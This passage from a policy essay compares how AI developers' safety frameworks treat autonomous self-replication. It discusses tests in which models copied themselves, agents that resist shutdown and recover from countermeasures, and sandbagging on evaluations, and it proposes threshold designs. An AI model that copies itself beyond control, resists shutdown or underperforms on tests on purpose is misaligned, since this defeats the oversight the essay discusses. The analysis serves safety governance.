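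In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The policy mentions autonomous replication only as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, dropped it from the thresholds, according to Air and colleagues.

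Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. The last applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. Replication could be one step in sabotage by such a system, but a public model spreading across strangers' TV boxes would not obviously qualify as one.

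### How OpenAI joined replication to adaptation

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta published in December 2023, tracked a broad category called "model autonomy". OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, split that category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with thresholds that require safeguards. Long-range autonomy and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became Research Categories, for which the company develops tests and studies how harm might occur. OpenAI said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough. As Air and colleagues point out, replication therefore no longer holds up a release.

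The new category requires much more than copying. A model must also be able to survive, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

To become a Tracked Category, a risk has to meet five criteria, and a fixed replicator would meet only some of them:

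- Plausible: yes, because worms have already shown how copying can lead to harm.
- Measurable: yes for copying, though severe harm is much harder to predict from a laboratory test.
- Severe: probably not, since Halstead and Righetti's rough limit for a data-destroying worm is $150 billion.
- New compared with the tools of 2021: mostly not, because ordinary worms could already spread without AI.
- Immediate or impossible to remedy: yes if the copies wipe data, but probably not if they only use computing power.

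OpenAI's definition also leaves out harm that depends on an ability in another Tracked Category, so an agent that spreads by breaking into computers would fall mainly under the cybersecurity rules. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A dangerous replicator could meet this threshold, but because of its skill at breaking into computers rather than its ability to copy itself.

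Replication's place in OpenAI's framework may change again, because the company was rewriting the framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Google DeepMind, Shanghai and the European Union

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Such a model would need to cover its own costs, but would not need to be able to recover from countermeasures. The second version, from February 2025, dropped this threshold.

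Shanghai AI Laboratory still treats self-replication as a separate risk. Version 1.5 of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, dated 15 February 2026, describes self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision, so copying alone is enough to meet the description.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists self-replication as one of several possible sources of "loss of control", along with deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Companies must assess the overall risk and define their own levels of acceptable risk, so the code has no separate threshold for copying. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but its definition does not mention replication.

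### Arguments for and against a threshold at copying

Opponents of treating replication alone as a danger threshold can point out that ordinary computer viruses and worms have copied themselves for decades without threatening civilisation, and that defenders eventually suppressed most of the large outbreaks. Defenders should also be able to suppress AI agents that cannot adapt, at least where they can reach most of the machines the agents run on.

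In tests at Fudan University, 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves, including one whose model could run on a good personal computer. These 11 had the ability that the Beijing statement rules out, yet no catastrophe followed. If governments had enforced that red line with a halt on development, it would have covered fairly weak models that people used for ordinary tasks.

Supporters can answer that a threshold should come before the harm, so crossing it safely does not prove it is in the wrong place. This is a good defence of a threshold that leads to more tests, but a weaker defence of one that requires a halt, because a halt is very disruptive even when the danger turns out to be small.

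The ability to replicate is also hard to remove, because copying files, installing software and starting a model are normal parts of running a server. A developer could train a model to refuse instructions to replicate itself, but the model might still follow the same steps if they were described as a routine installation. Removing the underlying skills would make the model much less useful for programming.

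The best practical argument for a threshold at copying is that copying is easy to test. An attempt costs a few dollars at the machine prices Air and colleagues give, and it succeeds if the new copy answers. Other abilities, such as automating research, are much harder to judge. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated research threshold then in force, but reported that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It revised the definition of its new threshold in April and again in July, and admitted that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice.

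Even a clear replication result may not be very informative, because it depends on how difficult the target is. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs against an easy target with no defenders, and a harder target would have given a lower figure. A replication threshold would therefore have to specify the target machine, how much help the agent receives and how often it must succeed. Otherwise, two laboratories could choose different targets and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

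Another reason to start with copying is that a developer who waits for evidence of adaptation may notice it too late. Something similar may have happened with automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

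A four-month delay could matter a lot for replication, because successive Claude models improved so quickly at the copying task. If a developer published a model's weights before anyone noticed that it could adapt, nobody could recall them.

But an early threshold becomes less useful as models improve. Once nearly every new model can copy itself, a positive result does not help anyone decide which models need stronger safeguards. Developers might then treat the threshold as a formality.

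Supporters can also point out that people could supply the missing adaptation, for example by giving the agents a memory or replacing the model. Testing the model in its original scaffold would not reveal what the agents could do after such changes. Opponents can reply that people have updated ordinary malware for decades, so the important question is how much of that work the AI would do for them. Both points suggest testing the model with the best scaffold available. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly counted abilities that a little further work could bring out. Testing with the best available scaffold would still miss improvements that nobody has invented yet.

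In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed, and he singles out autonomous replication. This is a strong objection to ignoring replication until the threat models are complete. It gives less support to treating copying alone as a reason to halt, because we know in unusual detail from computer worms what fixed copies do. There is more uncertainty about copies that can change their tactics.

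A rule could take effect once an agent can copy itself but reserve the strongest measures for agents that show capabilities beyond copying. This would fit the arguments on both sides, since those for a threshold at copying are mainly reasons to pay attention early, and those against it are mainly reasons to avoid drastic measures at that point.

### Copying as an early alarm

Developers could instead treat successful copying as a reason to run further tests. Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint shows how this could work. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its stricter security standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It would also share an update on its progress and begin testing for the full threshold and any additional risks.

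Replication could trigger an alarm when a model copies itself to an undefended machine in at least three of ten attempts. The developer would then test the model against defended machines and check whether it recovers from countermeasures. A false alarm would take up some researchers' time but would not stop useful work.

After the alarm, a company could repeat the copying test, announce that it was studying the result, and release the model anyway, so the rule would need to name the next test and set a deadline for it. A company may also drop a voluntary alarm when it revises its policy, as Anthropic did with its checkpoint after about 16 months.

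### A joint threshold for copying and adapting

A second alternative is a threshold that requires both replication and adaptation. The 2023 definition of autonomous replication and adaptation required both, and OpenAI's Research Category does too, in a more demanding form. A joint threshold focuses on the agents about which the record of old computer worms is least reassuring.

Its main disadvantage is that every added requirement gives the tests another chance to miss a dangerous model. Suppose a model has four abilities that a rule requires, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the ability it measures. If the errors are independent, the tests will detect all four only 41% of the time. A rule that required only copying would detect this model 80% of the time. (The percentages are only an illustration.)

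Some errors may also be deliberate. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, as a separate Research Category. It proposes several responses, including assuming a conservative upper limit on the model's abilities. With this approach, a developer using a joint threshold might have to count an ability as present whenever tests could not rule it out.

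The rule would also need to define how much recovery counts as adaptation. An agent that regains a tenth of its lost success probably could not keep its population growing. If any recovery counted, the rule would treat this agent the same as one that overcame every countermeasure within an hour.

### A threshold based on recovery time

A third alternative would measure how quickly the agents recover. The condition from the population models can be rearranged to give a limit. A population grows from one cycle to the next if its recovery time is shorter than

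growth rate × response lag ÷ decline rate.

The two rates and the recovery time would come from a laboratory test, and the response lag would come from real outbreaks. A model would cross the threshold if its recovery time was below the limit.

This limit depends on how good the defences are. If defenders halved their response lag, the limit would fall by half, and some models that had crossed the threshold would no longer cross it. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a similar principle, allowing a model to return to a lower safety level if defences against the relevant threats improved.

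The measurement would be much harder than a copying test, and the result would depend on the scaffold, the network and the skill of the defenders. A company that controlled all three could make its model look safe, so an outside organisation should set the conditions.

Recovery time also does not measure the harm that copies do before the first countermeasure arrives. WannaCry did most of its damage within hours, without adapting. A rule based on recovery time would therefore need a separate limit on the damage a model could do before that first countermeasure.

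### One agent under the three rules

A hypothetical agent carries its own weights and tries to copy itself once a day. As in the worked example from the population models, its population grows at a rate of 0.4 per day until defenders patch the main flaw and distribute a signature, then shrinks at 0.25 per day.

In its original scaffold, the agent starts each attempt with an empty memory and does not recover during a 60-day test. In a repeat of the test with a scaffold that lets copies share notes, the agent finds other ways in, and after 40 days its population is growing at the original rate again.

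If real defenders took 20 days to respond, the limit on recovery time would be 0.4 × 20 ÷ 0.25 = 32 days. The agent with notes needs 40 days to recover, so its population would shrink to about a seventh of its size each cycle. If defenders took 30 days, the limit would be 48 days, and the population would grow about sevenfold each cycle, as long as it did not run out of machines.

| Rule | Original scaffold | Shared notes, 20-day response | Shared notes, 30-day response |
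|---|---|---|---|
| Red line at copying | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Early alarm | Further tests | Further tests | Further tests |
| Joint threshold | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Recovery time | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |

The joint threshold gives a different result once the copies can share notes, even though their weights are the same. The result under the recovery-time threshold also changes when defenders respond more slowly. The red line and the early alarm each give the same result in all three cases, but the alarm triggers the tests that reveal the differences.

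Despite these verdicts, the first outbreak could still do harm. With a 20-day response lag, the agent in its original scaffold could do about $730 million of damage if it wiped the machines it infected. That is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but a government might want to prevent it.

The three rules could also work in sequence. Copying would trigger the alarm, and the developer would then have to test for adaptation and measure the recovery time. The rule would need to cover cases where the developer never completed those tests or got an unclear result. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a useful default for such cases, which was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that it was sufficiently below it.

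If this default were applied to replication, a developer whose model can copy itself would have to show by a fixed date that the model recovers too slowly to sustain an outbreak, or adopt the stricter safeguards. For a model with public weights, that date would have to come before publication, because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies that others have already downloaded.
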